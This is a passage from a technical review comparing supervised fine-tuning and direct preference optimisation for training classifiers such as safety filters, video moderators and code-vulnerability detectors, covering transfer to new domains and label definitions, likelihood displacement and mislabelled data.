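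Some scores fell, which the averages don't show. When trained on pairs from several models, the 1B filter improved from 86.0 to 89.0 at recognising refusals but fell from 78.6 to 77.2 on harmful prompts. Detection of harmful replies improved at every size, by 0.9 to 1.5 points. This is the most convincing of the results because the test has more than 7,800 replies.

Liu, Gao and colleagues attribute the advantage of using several models to the greater diversity of the hard examples. But the combined set contained the model's own pairs plus the new ones, so the advantage could also come from having more data. A test with equal numbers of pairs would separate the two explanations.

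It is also unclear how much of the gain came from DPO's contrast, because the team included the SFT loss in the same stage to keep the model from collapsing. They gave it a weight of 2 and set β to 0.01. At the start of training, the margin m is zero, and the DPO part of the loss pushes up the log-probability of the chosen answer with a strength of

β × σ(0) = 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

If the SFT part sums over the tokens of the answer, its push on the same quantity is 2, which is 400 times as strong as DPO's. If it averages over tokens, the push is 2 divided by the length of the answer. The filter's answers average about 260 tokens, so the push would be about 0.008, still stronger than DPO's. The stage was therefore largely continued SFT on correct answers to hard examples, with a penalty on wrong ones. Running it again without the penalty would show what the rejected answers contributed.

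The team also asked three people to recheck a sample of GuardReasoner's errors on the test sets, with its explanations to hand. After the labels were corrected, the 8B model's F1 on harmful prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9, while that of GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step, rose from 78.0 to 81.3. GuardReasoner's gain is probably inflated, since the annotators reviewed its errors and saw its explanations. Even so, many of the apparent errors seem to have been disputable labels. A method that gives extra SFT to every text the model fails on, as DT-Guard's does, will also put more weight on any mislabelled texts in the training set.

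### Short videos and word labels

The largest gain from a DPO stage in moderation comes from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. In *VLM as Policy*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 24,562 videos to identify videos that break the platform's rules from their images, text and viewers' comments. After SFT, they sampled several answers per video and paired correct answers with incorrect ones for DPO.

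Adding the DPO stage raised accuracy on 1,000 test videos from 87.4% to 92.4%. The share of harmful videos the model caught rose from 80.8% to 84.6%, and the share of acceptable videos it correctly passed rose from 92.2% to 98.1%. Because both rates improved, the gain can't be explained by the model simply flagging more or fewer videos.

Some of the DPO pairs came from human corrections rather than sampling. Reviewers had corrected faulty rationales while preparing the data, and the team paired each corrected version with the faulty one. SFT had used only the rationales that were right from the start, so the DPO data added new human judgements as well as rejected answers. The team did not try SFT on the corrected rationales.

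The gains were much smaller in sequence labelling, where a model labels every word in a sentence, for example as part of a person's name or a place. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *DIRECT*, used the correct labelling as the chosen answer. For the rejected answer, they looked for a sample from the model that closely matched the correct text but had the worst labels. They compared two models with and without DPO on eight datasets, using 1,000 training sentences from each dataset.

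DPO improved F1 by about half a point on average, and by more than one point only on Weibo, a set of Chinese social media posts. That average does not account for an inconsistency in one result. For Llama on a dataset of résumés, the paper reports the score with DPO as 95.13 in one place and 93.13 in another. The score without DPO was 94.94, so DPO either raised it by 0.19 points or lowered it by 1.81.

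Chosen answers from the dataset caused no collapse here, unlike in the experiment on factual questions. Every answer repeats the sentence and adds labels in a fixed format, which leaves little difference in style for DPO to learn.

### Security flaws in code

*From SFT to RL* compares SFT with three methods that also learn from wrong answers. The task is to decide whether a piece of C or C++ code has a security flaw. The test pairs each flawed function with its developers' later repair, which may differ by a single line, so superficial cues are much less useful. A model succeeds on a pair only if it finds the flaw in the original and doesn't report it in the repaired version.

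The team split the data by date, so the test code was newer than the training code. The test set has 985 pairs, and each model attempted every pair eight times. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked whether the explanation named the true cause of the flaw. The researchers reviewed 400 of its verdicts and disagreed with one.

All the trained models started from Qwen3-4B. For SFT, a stronger model wrote up to eight analyses of each function, and the team kept correct ones. For DPO, the SFT model wrote eight answers, and the team paired correct with incorrect ones. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) extends the SFT loss with a term that favours the chosen answer, and it needs no reference model. GRPO is an online method, so it keeps sampling new answers from the model during training.

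| Training | Both versions right | Both right at least once in eight attempts | Flaw found in flawed version | Same flaw reported in repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 22.2% | 8.6% | 4.9% |
| SFT | 15.0% | 34.6% | 17.3% | 5.4% |
| SFT, then ORPO | 15.1% | 36.2% | 18.1% | 7.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.9% | 40.3% | 19.8% | 7.0% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 21.1% | 47.0% | 26.0% | 10.0% |

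DPO improved on SFT by two points and GRPO by six. The last two columns, which are sums of the study's outcome categories, show that both methods also made the model more likely to report flaws. The SFT model found 3.2 flaws for every one it wrongly reported in repaired code, compared with 2.8 after DPO and 2.6 after GRPO.

GRPO did better than DPO partly because it trains on the model's current mistakes, whereas the DPO pairs contain mistakes that the SFT model made before DPO began. It also had better feedback. When the judge only marked each explanation as right or wrong, GRPO got 18.8% of the pairs right. The rest of its lead came when the judge used a detailed scoring guide for each function, which also gave credit for finding the right line and explaining the consequences. GRPO took about 384 hours of processor time, compared with 16 for all of the SFT, DPO and ORPO models together.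 *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), a safety filter for text, images, video and audio, also uses GRPO after SFT, on examples that are neither trivial nor impossible for the SFT model.

The study gives a reason for caution about choosing pairs by label alone. The untrained model correctly called the code flawed in 138 of 400 sampled answers about flawed functions, but only about 15 of those identified the real cause. If a developer had used the label to pick chosen answers, roughly nine in ten would have contained a wrong explanation, and DPO would have made such explanations more likely. When the team used GRPO with a reward based only on the label, the model ended up worse than after SFT. DT-Guard and GuardReasoner both pick their chosen answers by label. Lucky guesses are probably rarer in moderation, where the evidence is usually in the text, but neither team measured how often they occur.

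Failed examples are also harder to repair in this task. One option, used by Liu, Gao and colleagues, is to show a stronger model the correct answer and have it write the rationale. With code, a model trained by SFT on such rationales got only a third as many pairs right as one trained on rationales written without the answer. The stronger model had seen the official description of each flaw, and the model trained on its rationales learned to invent similar details, such as catalogue numbers for nonexistent flaws.

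Leaving out the easiest and hardest examples also lowered accuracy. The team removed the pairs of functions that the SFT model had got right in all eight attempts or in none, then ran GRPO on the rest. The share of test pairs the model got right fell from 18.8% to 16.0%. Most of the training data was very hard for the model, so the filter removed a large part of it. Some of those pairs might have become useful later, because a model that fails on a pair at the start of training may succeed after a few hundred steps.

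DPO on a fixed set of pairs has the same limitation, since a text that fails the first sort never enters the preference stage. A developer can avoid this by sampling again after each round. Lu and colleagues do so on Kuaishou's live platform. Each day they collect a few hundred cases where their model's classification conflicts with viewers' reactions, have people check the labels, and run DPO again.

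## Performance on datasets and label definitions not seen in training

Kuaishou can retrain its video filter every day to keep up with changes in the videos. Most classifiers are trained once and then used to label texts from new sources, sometimes under new label definitions. If penalising rejected answers produces a more robust decision rule, DPO's advantage over SFT should be larger on these texts than on held-out examples from the training source.

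### Four kinds of change

A classifier can face at least four kinds of change after training. Here is how each might look for a triage model that learned from messages to Stanford's adult clinics:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Output format | The software expects "1" or "2" instead of "urgent" or "nonurgent" |
| Subject domain | The messages are about young children instead of adults |
| Dataset source | Adult patients of another hospital write the messages, using a different app |
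| Label definition | "Urgent" means a reply within the hour instead of the same day |

Unlike the other changes, a new label definition can reverse the correct answer for the same message. A model that has learned the old rule well will then assign the wrong label with high confidence unless it applies the new definition, which usually appears in the prompt.

Real datasets often differ in several of these ways at once. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review, describes a comparison of the texts under each label in several datasets. Texts labelled "hate speech" in one dataset were very different from those labelled "hate speech" in another, but fairly close to those labelled "identity hate" in a third. In *Towards Weakly-Supervised Hate Speech Classification Across Datasets* (2023), Jin, Wanner and colleagues blame such labelling differences and unsystematic data collection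 for supervised models' poor results on datasets they weren't trained on.

In one set of tests in *xList-Hate* (2026), a version of Mistral 7B trained with supervised learning had an AUROC of 0.925 on the dataset it was trained on and averaged 0.862 on four others. AUROC here is the chance that a hateful post gets a higher score than a harmless one. The drop could come from new topics, new sources or new definitions, and the average doesn't separate their effects.

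### New output formats

In *METIS-SPECS*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared SFT and DPO on a change of output format. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, to solve problems and set out its reasoning and answer in a fixed layout. SFT used the chosen answers, DPO paired the same answers with rejected ones, and a third version added the two losses.

In the trained format, SFT improved fastest. DPO started more slowly but did better when the test asked for a different format. The combined loss did best overall on a measure that the team calls the generalisation factor. If G(seen) is the improvement over the starting model in the trained format and G(new) is the improvement in the new one, then

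generalisation factor = 5 × G(seen) × G(new) / (4 × G(seen) + G(new))

This is a harmonic mean weighted towards the new format. A model that gains 20 points in the trained format and 5 in the new one scores 5.9, while a model that gains 12 and 10 scores 10.3.

In training, the model put its reasoning between "think" tags and its answer between "answer" tags. The test prompt changed only the tag names, to "cot" and "response". SFT may have done worse because the model kept writing the old tags, even if its reasoning was just as good. The experiment shows transfer across formats in reasoning tasks, which is much narrower than transfer to new subjects or definitions.

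The rejected answers in the full METIS-SPECS method are also unusual because they reach the correct result, as the chosen answers do, and only break the required format. The equivalent for triage would be two answers that both give the label "urgent", one with a missing tag. Such a pair can't teach the model which label is wrong.

Chen and colleagues also tried pairs that differed in correctness as well as format. The average score on five benchmarks was 47.7 with these pairs and 47.3 with pairs that differed only in format. After a further round of reinforcement learning, the format-only pairs gave the higher score, 50.0 compared with 48.7 for the mixed pairs. A model that had SFT before the same reinforcement learning reached 47.7.

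### New benchmarks for models that read images

*RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* comes closer to a matched comparison on new datasets. The team trained models with SFT and DPO on the same 20,000 examples, with SFT using only the chosen answers, and tested both on 16 benchmarks of questions about images. The examples came from a collection made for preference training, which might favour DPO, so the team repeated the comparison on examples that suit SFT better, with short chosen answers.

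| Training examples | 1.5B model, SFT | 1.5B model, DPO | 3B model, SFT | 3B model, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 59.1 | 61.0 | 62.3 | 63.9 |
| Answers under 60 words, no marked reasoning | 59.5 | 60.8 | 62.9 | 63.5 |
| Answers under 30 words | 59.3 | 60.1 | 62.5 | 63.0 |

DPO stayed ahead of SFT on average, but with the shortest answers its lead fell from 1.9 to 0.8 points for the smaller model and from 1.7 to 0.5 for the larger one. On questions that depend mostly on knowledge, the larger model did slightly better with SFT in both reruns. With one-word labels, DPO's lead might shrink further or disappear.

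The same models were also tested on three benchmarks without images. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, DPO beat SFT by 7.4 points with the 0.5B model and 12.1 with the 1.5B model. On HellaSwag and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two methods were within 1.6 points of each other. The team tentatively suggests that the training examples overlapped with the subjects in MMLU but not with the other two tests. If so, DPO's advantage was largest where the test most resembled the training data, the opposite of what the transfer argument predicts.

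Two of the additional image tests consist mainly of yes-or-no questions, so they are the closest in the study to classification. On POPE, where the questions are about whether an object is in a picture, the 0.5B model's F1 was 84.4 with SFT and 87.5 with DPO, while the 1.5B model's was 86.5 with SFT and 86.6 with DPO. On HallusionBench, which uses pictures that are easy to misread, DPO raised accuracy from 33.2% to 37.9% for the 0.5B model and from 40.8% to 48.8% for the 1.5B model. These results favour DPO, although the models had trained on longer answers rather than on "yes" and "no".

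DPO was also less affected by unusual training data. When 80% of the examples had very long answers or special reasoning marks, the SFT model's average score fell from 62.2 to 53.2, while the DPO model's stayed about the same. The benchmarks hadn't changed, so this measures how much the training damages the model, not how well the model handles new tests. SFT trains the model to copy the chosen answers, so the model may have picked up a long-winded style that scores badly on short questions. The DPO model's average also fell, from 61.0 to 54.7, when it was trained on 150,000 examples with otherwise unchanged settings.

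### New subject domains

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) reach a less favourable conclusion about DPO in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. In their main experiment, they trained models to summarise informal Reddit posts and then tested them on news articles. A judge model compared each summary with one written by a person, and the win rate is the percentage of cases where the judge preferred the tested model's summary. The table shows win rates for Llama 3.1 8B.

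| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| SFT on Reddit | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| DPO on Reddit, without SFT | 85.2 | 38.3 |
| SFT then DPO, both on Reddit | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| SFT on Reddit and news, then DPO on Reddit | 87.7 | 68.5 |

Karouzos and colleagues call DPO and similar methods brittle because of the gap between their win rates on Reddit and on news. After SFT and DPO on Reddit, the model's win rate was 31.8 points lower on news than on Reddit, compared with 23.5 points lower after SFT alone. They describe this as over-specialisation in the training domain.

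But the gap can grow while performance on the new domain improves. Adding DPO raised the win rate on news from 36.1 to 58.1, and the gap widened only because the Reddit score rose more. The same happened with OLMo 3 7B, the other model in the study. Its win rate on news was 40.4 after SFT on both domains, and DPO on Reddit alone raised it to 66.9. A developer who cares about news summaries would choose the DPO model in both cases.

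The improvement is harder to attribute to rejected answers because the DPO models had an extra stage of training. When each method was used alone on Reddit, DPO beat SFT by 25.6 points on Reddit but by only 2.2 points on news. Another comparison used each method on Reddit as a second stage, after SFT on news. The win rate on news was 56.4 with SFT as the second stage and 56.8 with DPO. This comparison is still imperfect, because SFT learned from single summaries while DPO learned from pairs that people had ranked.

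SFT on Reddit may have helped prepare the model for DPO. When the team trained with SFT on news, then SFT on Reddit, then DPO on Reddit, the win rate on news reached 65.6. The team did not train a version with another round of SFT in place of DPO, so the cause of this nine-point gain is uncertain.

Training on the new domain made a much larger difference than the choice between SFT and DPO. A larger model wrote summaries of news articles, which were used as the chosen answers, with the original human summaries as the rejected ones. SFT on the new summaries raised the win rate on news to 83.4. SFT followed by DPO on the same material reached only 78.5, so the rejected answers didn't help here.

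To find out whether the benefit came from the larger model's skill or the news material, the team also had that model summarise Reddit posts. Training on those summaries gave win rates on news of 44.2 with SFT and 62.9 with DPO, so most of the benefit came from using news articles. SFT on a tenth of the news summaries did as well as SFT on all of them. For a clinic that expands to a new hospital, the nearest equivalent would be to label some of that hospital's messages before choosing a loss.

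DPO made little difference when the change of domain was smaller. Models trained to answer engineering questions were tested on cooking questions, and Llama's win rate was 60.1 after SFT alone and 61.5 after SFT and DPO. Some answers treated roasting a turkey as a heat-transfer problem, and the judge accepted them as helpful. When the team told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style, the win rates fell to 57.1 and 57.6.

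In a safety test, DPO made one model, OLMo, clearly less safe. After OLMo learned from the larger model's safe replies to requests involving violence, 95.6% of its own replies to such requests were safe. After DPO on the same material, only 63.1% were safe. With KTO and ORPO, the figure stayed above 95%. All these tasks involve writing full replies, so they show what can happen when the domain changes, but not how often it happens with classification labels.

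### Rewards from DPO and from a separate model

An older objection to DPO is that it generalises less well than methods with a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's implied reward is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, so the model can compare two answers and choose the one with the higher reward. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that this implied reward generalises less well than a separately trained reward model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes this weakness as worst when the data change and treats it as a trade-off for DPO's simpler training.

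This finding shows only that a separate reward model may make better use of rejected answers. It doesn't favour SFT, because both kinds of reward learn from pairs of chosen and rejected answers, and comparing them can't show whether the rejected ones are useful.

Judging by implied reward also differs from classifying. In the earlier example where training moves the label gap from −3 to −1, the implied reward is higher for the correct label, but the classifier still outputs the wrong one.

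Karouzos and colleagues later provided evidence about the outputs themselves. Besides DPO, they tested GRPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning method developers commonly used before DPO. For both GRPO and PPO, they trained Llama with scores from a separate reward model.

| Method, after SFT on Reddit | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 |
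| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 |

GRPO and PPO, which use a separate reward model, had much smaller gaps between domains than DPO, or did better on news than on Reddit. But all three methods were within two points of each other on the news articles, so GRPO and PPO looked more robust mainly because they did worse on Reddit. This fits early results in *Direct Preference Optimization*, where DPO generalised about as well as PPO, although the paper called for a fuller study. The weakness that Lin and colleagues found in the implied reward therefore doesn't necessarily make a DPO model's own answers worse on new material.

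### New label definitions

None of the studies covered here compares SFT and DPO on bare labels across different datasets with matched training. The triage study had no transfer test, and the DT-Guard and GuardReasoner studies had no continued-SFT control. These studies therefore don't establish whether flipped labels improve a classifier's transfer.

Penalising rejected labels may not help a model apply a definition it did not see in training. Suppose every training prompt contains the rule that urgent messages need a reply the same day. Because the rule never varies, the model can reach a low loss without using it, under either supervised tuning or direct preference optimisation. A rejected label shows that "nonurgent" is wrong for a message under that rule, but it does not show how the answer would change under a different one.

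DPO could make the model less likely to follow a changed label definition. Suppose that replacing the same-day rule with a one-hour rule makes a message nonurgent and lowers its label gap by 3. An SFT model that gave "urgent" a probability of 0.9 has a label gap of 2.2, which falls to −0.8, so the model correctly switches to "nonurgent". If DPO with a small β has widened the gap to 10, the gap falls to 7 and the model keeps the old label. This assumes that the new rule lowers the gap by the same amount in both models, which nobody has measured.

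### Rationales as a rival explanation

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, improved results on unseen definitions without training on rejected answers. They used SFT to train Llama 3.1 8B to decide whether prompts and replies were harmful. They trained one version on labels alone and another on labels plus rationales that DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, had written after seeing the correct labels.

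They then gave the models safety policies that weren't in the training data. One benchmark, DynaGuardrail, includes rules against giving financial or tax advice. The other, CoSA, includes settings such as games or films where slurs or graphic descriptions may be acceptable, so the correct label can contradict what the model learned in training. The table shows F1 on ordinary safety benchmarks, each policy benchmark, and the new policies overall.

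| Training | Ordinary safety | DynaGuardrail | CoSA | New policies overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.832 | 0.871 | 0.818 | 0.845 |
| With rationales | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.878 |
| With rationales, 5,000 examples | 0.842 | 0.879 | 0.862 | 0.871 |
| With one-sentence rationales | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.837 | 0.854 |

Rationales raised F1 on the new policies from 0.845 to 0.878. Nearly all of the gain came from CoSA, where the policies differ most from the training data. On DynaGuardrail, which overlaps more with the training categories, F1 rose by only 0.005. Short rationales were enough for ordinary safety benchmarks but lost most of the benefit on CoSA, perhaps because applying an unfamiliar rule takes more steps.

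The model seems to benefit both from learning with rationales and from writing them. Sreedhar and colleagues trained another version on a mixture of examples with and without rationales. It scored 0.855 on the new policies when it gave only a label and 0.868 when it reasoned first. The differences are small, and the F1 score on CoSA can vary by about 0.02 between repeated runs of the same model, so these results only roughly separate the two benefits.

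General practice at reasoning may also explain part of the gain. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, but not as a safety filter, scored 0.836 on the new policies, compared with 0.788 for the ordinary Llama model. Its score was nearly as high as the labels-only filter's, although it did much worse than that filter on ordinary safety, where it scored 0.684.

The study mentions DPO as an option but didn't test it, which the team lists as a limitation. The team had a trained filter answer each example four times, and it was right every time on 85% of them. They treated examples with two or three correct answers as difficult, added extra copies of these to the training set and ran SFT again. This improved F1 on ordinary safety by about half a point and left the score on the new policies at 0.875. GRPO on the difficult examples lowered the overall score. The results show that rejected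 answers aren't necessary for better transfer, but not whether they would have improved it further.

Training on rationales doesn't always help on new data. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety filter for the gaming platform Roblox, also trained with SFT only. On the six public benchmarks from outside its training sources, average F1 was 81.9 with rationales in the training data and 80.9 without them. On individual benchmarks, the effect of rationales ranged from a gain of 3.9 points to a loss of 1.2. On Roblox's own policy, the filter scored 82.3 without rationales and 79.6 with them.

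### Broader training data

The content of the training data made a far larger difference to the Roblox filter. Its 384,000 training examples included about 174,000 synthetic ones, which language models had written from Roblox's policy document. When the team left these out, F1 on Roblox's policy fell from 79.6 to 20.3. The policy covers soliciting donations, directing users to other platforms and other matters that public safety datasets rarely include. Because the filter learned this policy from the synthetic examples, its score of 79.6 isn't evidence of transfer to an unseen definition.

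The synthetic examples also helped on benchmarks with other label definitions. Without them, F1 fell from 70.3 to 49.2 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark and from 79.1 to 74.8 on ToxicChat. Some of the drop may be due to having less data, because removing the synthetic examples cut the training set by 45%.

Sreedhar and colleagues also found that broader data helped. They added conversations with instructions limiting the topics a chatbot may discuss, and trained the model to recognise replies that break those instructions. This task requires the model to apply a rule that changes from one conversation to the next, although it isn't about safety. F1 on the new policies rose from 0.871 to 0.893, mostly because of CoSA, where it rose from 0.862 to 0.909.

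Varying the rule during training encourages the model to use it. Suppose the training data contains the same patient message twice, once with the same-day rule and the label "urgent", and once with the one-hour rule and the label "nonurgent". A model that ignores the rule gives both prompts the same answer and gets at least one wrong. To reduce the loss on both, it has to combine the rule with the message. This works for SFT as well as DPO, because the useful contrast is between two prompts rather than between two answers to the same prompt.

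In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) combined 36 English hate-speech datasets into about 650,000 training examples, the broadest dataset in this group. They used SFT to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which they call HIPPO. They kept the original labels, whereas earlier attempts to merge such datasets often reduced every label to hateful or not hateful. They also turned each dataset into questions, with 61 subtasks in all. Some subtasks require the model to write text, such as a polite rewording of a toxic comment.

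HIPPO averaged 70.3 across 17 tasks, compared with 68.0 for models that each trained on a single dataset, and it beat them on 14. On two tasks, classifying the type and target of misogynistic posts, the score rose from 64.3 to 73.4. HIPPO had trained on other examples from the same datasets, so these are same-distribution tests. They show that mixing many definitions doesn't have to make a model worse at applying each one. Edman and colleagues also report substantial improvements on new domains and in other languages, which is more direct evidence that broad data helps transfer.

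HIPPO doesn't isolate the effect of breadth, because it was also trained on many more examples than the single-dataset models. Its basic prompt also names a category such as "hateful" without defining it. If two datasets define that word differently, the model may see the same question with two different correct answers. Including each dataset's definition in the prompt would let the model distinguish them, and would allow testing on a definition it hasn't seen.

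## How preference training fails on labels

Broader training data doesn't prevent failures caused by the DPO loss. The loss compares the correct label with only one wrong label, and it measures improvement over the reference model, not whether the final label is right. The loss can therefore fall while a classifier keeps giving wrong labels, even to texts in its training data.

### A lower loss and a less likely correct label

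Suppose a model labels posts as hate, offensive or normal. A developer runs DPO on an offensive post, with "hate" as the rejected label. The table shows one possible outcome.

| | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "offensive" (correct) | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability of "hate" (rejected) | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Probability of "normal" | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| DPO loss, β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.585 |
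| SFT loss | 1.20 | 1.61 |

The gap between "offensive" and "hate" rises from zero to log(0.20 / 0.02), or 2.30, so the DPO loss falls to −log σ(0.23), or 0.585. But the model still labels the post "normal", and the correct label is less likely than before. Restricting the output to the three labels wouldn't help, because "normal" is one of them.

Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for this kind of fall in the chosen answer's probability. Pal and colleagues (2024) had already linked it to pairs whose answers differ by only a few words. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives a more extreme example, with a third answer, neither chosen nor rejected, that the reference model never produces. A model that produces this third answer 90% of the time and the chosen answer 10% of the time still minimises the DPO loss.

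### Why the third label gains

With one-token labels, DPO directly pushes only the scores of the chosen and rejected labels. The third score can still move, because the model computes all three from the same internal features. Write h for the list of features that the model extracts from a post, and W(k) for the list of weights belonging to label k. The label's score is the dot product W(k) · h, which multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. DPO changes the features in the direction

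change in h ∝ W(chosen) − W(rejected)

so the score of any label k changes in proportion to

W(k) · [W(chosen) − W(rejected)]

A hypothetical model has two features, how hostile a post seems and how strongly it targets a group. In the invented weights below, the difference between "offensive" and "hate" is (−1, −2). One step of size 0.46 in that direction produces the probabilities in the earlier example.

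| Label | Weight on hostility | Weight on targeting | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive (correct) | 1 | 0 | −0.46 |
| Hate (rejected) | 2 | 2 | −2.76 |
| Normal | −1.3 | 0 | +0.60 |

"Hate" has larger weights than "offensive" on both features. The step therefore favours "offensive" over "hate" by making the post seem less hostile and less targeted. A less hostile post also looks more normal.

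If the label weights stay fixed, the chosen label's own score falls when

W(chosen) · W(rejected) > |W(chosen)|²

where |W(chosen)|² is the sum of the squared weights. In the example, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1. Training usually changes the label weights too, which raises the chosen score and adds |h|² to the right side of the condition. The danger is greatest when the two labels have similar weights and the rejected label's weights are larger.

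Even if the chosen label's score rises, the label loses probability when that rise is smaller than the average change across all labels, weighted by their probabilities. Razin and colleagues derive these results for a simplified model in which training can change the features freely. They also prove that if the features stay fixed, training on a single pair of one-token answers never makes the chosen one less likely.

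SFT would change the features differently because its gradient includes every label. For the same post, it would move them in the direction (0.62, −0.60), making the post seem more hostile but less targeted. This would raise the score for "offensive" and lower the score for "normal".

The damage may not appear at once. In the example, the probability of "offensive" first rises to about 0.31, then falls once "hate" has little probability left. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in a small network that chose among ten answers to four prompts. The chosen answers became more likely early in training and less likely later, while answers absent from the pairs gained probability.

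### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes another way the chosen answer can lose probability, called the squeezing effect. Pushing one answer down raises the score of every other answer in proportion to its probability, so most of the freed probability goes to the answer that was already most likely. Suppose the chosen answer, "offensive", has a probability of 0.20, the rejected answer, "hate", has 0.02, and "normal" has 0.78. A step of size 1 that only penalises "hate" lowers "offensive" to 0.13 and raises "normal" to 0.87.

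The effect is strongest when the rejected answer is already unlikely. For models that read images, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) also attributes the effect to easy rejected answers. A wrong label drawn at random is often unlikely already, whereas a mistake sampled from the model usually starts with a higher probability.

With one-token labels, however, DPO's upward push on the chosen label cancels the side effects of its downward push on the rejected one. Razin and colleagues therefore argue that squeezing can't fully explain displacement. If the answers contain rationales, the two pushes act on different text after the answers diverge, so the upward push may no longer cancel those side effects. Shared features thus explain displacement better for one-token labels, while squeezing may matter more for long answers.

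Yan and colleagues also explain displacement by how steeply the loss changes with each answer's probability. The slope is larger for the rejected answer than for the chosen one by a factor of p(chosen) / p(rejected), which is 10 at the end of the three-label example. But training changes probabilities through the scores, and DPO pushes the scores of two one-token labels equally hard, so this imbalance alone doesn't explain displacement with bare labels.

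### One-word answers in real models

Razin and colleagues tested three models on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They gave each model one pass of SFT on the chosen words, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Chosen word | Rejected word | Probability of chosen word | Words that gained |
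|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Other spellings of "no", and "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", and "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", and "no" |

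When the chosen and rejected words were opposites, the probability went mostly to other spellings of the chosen word. This would barely affect results in software that pools the spellings of a label, but software that accepts only one exact spelling would count many answers as invalid. When the words were similar in meaning, some of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning, much as "normal" gains probability when the pair is "offensive" and "hate".

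Training on one prompt is an extreme test, and displacement doesn't always happen with short labels. When Yuan, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-2 to label tweets, the chosen label became more likely if it was a single word. A full dataset also contains pairs that penalise each label. If there are three labels and the rejected one is picked at random from the two wrong ones, about half the pairs for offensive posts reject "normal". If the developer always rejects "hate" for these posts because it is the most plausible mistake, none do.

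### Wrong labels that DPO leaves in place

DPO can also leave the rejected label more probable than the correct one, even with only two labels. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* points out that the loss can fall while the ranking stays wrong.

Suppose the reference model is right on 80 of 100 messages. On the other 20, it gives the correct label a probability of 0.02 and the wrong one 0.90, a label gap of −3.81. If training with β = 0.1 adds a margin of 3 to every message, the average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.55 and every margin is positive. But accuracy is still 80%, because those 20 messages still have a negative gap, −0.81. Further training might correct them, but a developer who watches only the loss or the margin could stop too soon.

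The SFT loss is easier to interpret. If it is below 0.69 for a one-token label, the correct label has a probability above one half, so the model must rank it first.

Some preference losses avoid the problem by leaving out the reference model. Liu and colleagues' survey of DPO describes two of them, RRHF and SLiC-HF. The ranking part of RRHF's loss reaches zero only when the better answer has the higher average log-probability per token. SLiC-HF widens the log-probability gap between the two answers until it reaches a fixed target. Both add an SFT loss on a good answer.

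### Mislabelled texts

If a dataset wrongly labels an urgent message as nonurgent, the preference pair has "nonurgent" as the chosen answer and "urgent" as the rejected one, so DPO lowers the probability of the true label. SFT does too, and it often gives mislabelled examples more weight than correctly labelled ones. For example, if a model assigns "urgent" a probability of 0.95 for each of two urgent messages, and one is mislabelled, SFT gives the mislabelled message 19 times as much weight as the other.

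In DPO, the weight on each pair depends on β. If the margin is 5 for a correctly labelled pair and −5 for a mislabelled one, the mislabelled pair gets 1.6 times as much weight when β is 0.1 and about 150 times as much when β is 1. A small β therefore limits the influence of individual errors, though this protection comes from the weighting and not from the rejected labels.

The choice of rejected label matters when the list of labels is longer. With six labels, if the developer picks the rejected label at random, the true label will be the rejected one in about one in five mislabelled pairs. If the developer always rejects the most plausible alternative, this will happen much more often, because annotators tend to confuse similar labels.

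Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of the pairs in modern preference datasets are wrong or inconsistent. Their method gives less weight to doubtful pairs. It estimates the probability w that a recorded preference is correct as

w = p × r / [p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r)]

where p is σ(βm), the trained model's estimate that the chosen answer is better, and r is the estimated reliability of the annotator. If r is 0.9 and p is 0.1, w is 0.5. The push on βm then drops from 0.9 in ordinary DPO to w − p, or 0.4. If p is 0.01, it drops from 0.99 to 0.07.

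This method improved chat answers in Cao and colleagues' own tests. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that compares each answer with a reference answer, Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate was 28.5% with DPO and 35.5% with the new weighting. Llama-3-8B's rose from 40.8% to 44.1%. Mistral's gain ranged from 1.6 to 7.0 points depending on the settings, and the largest gain came from the settings the team used in its main results.

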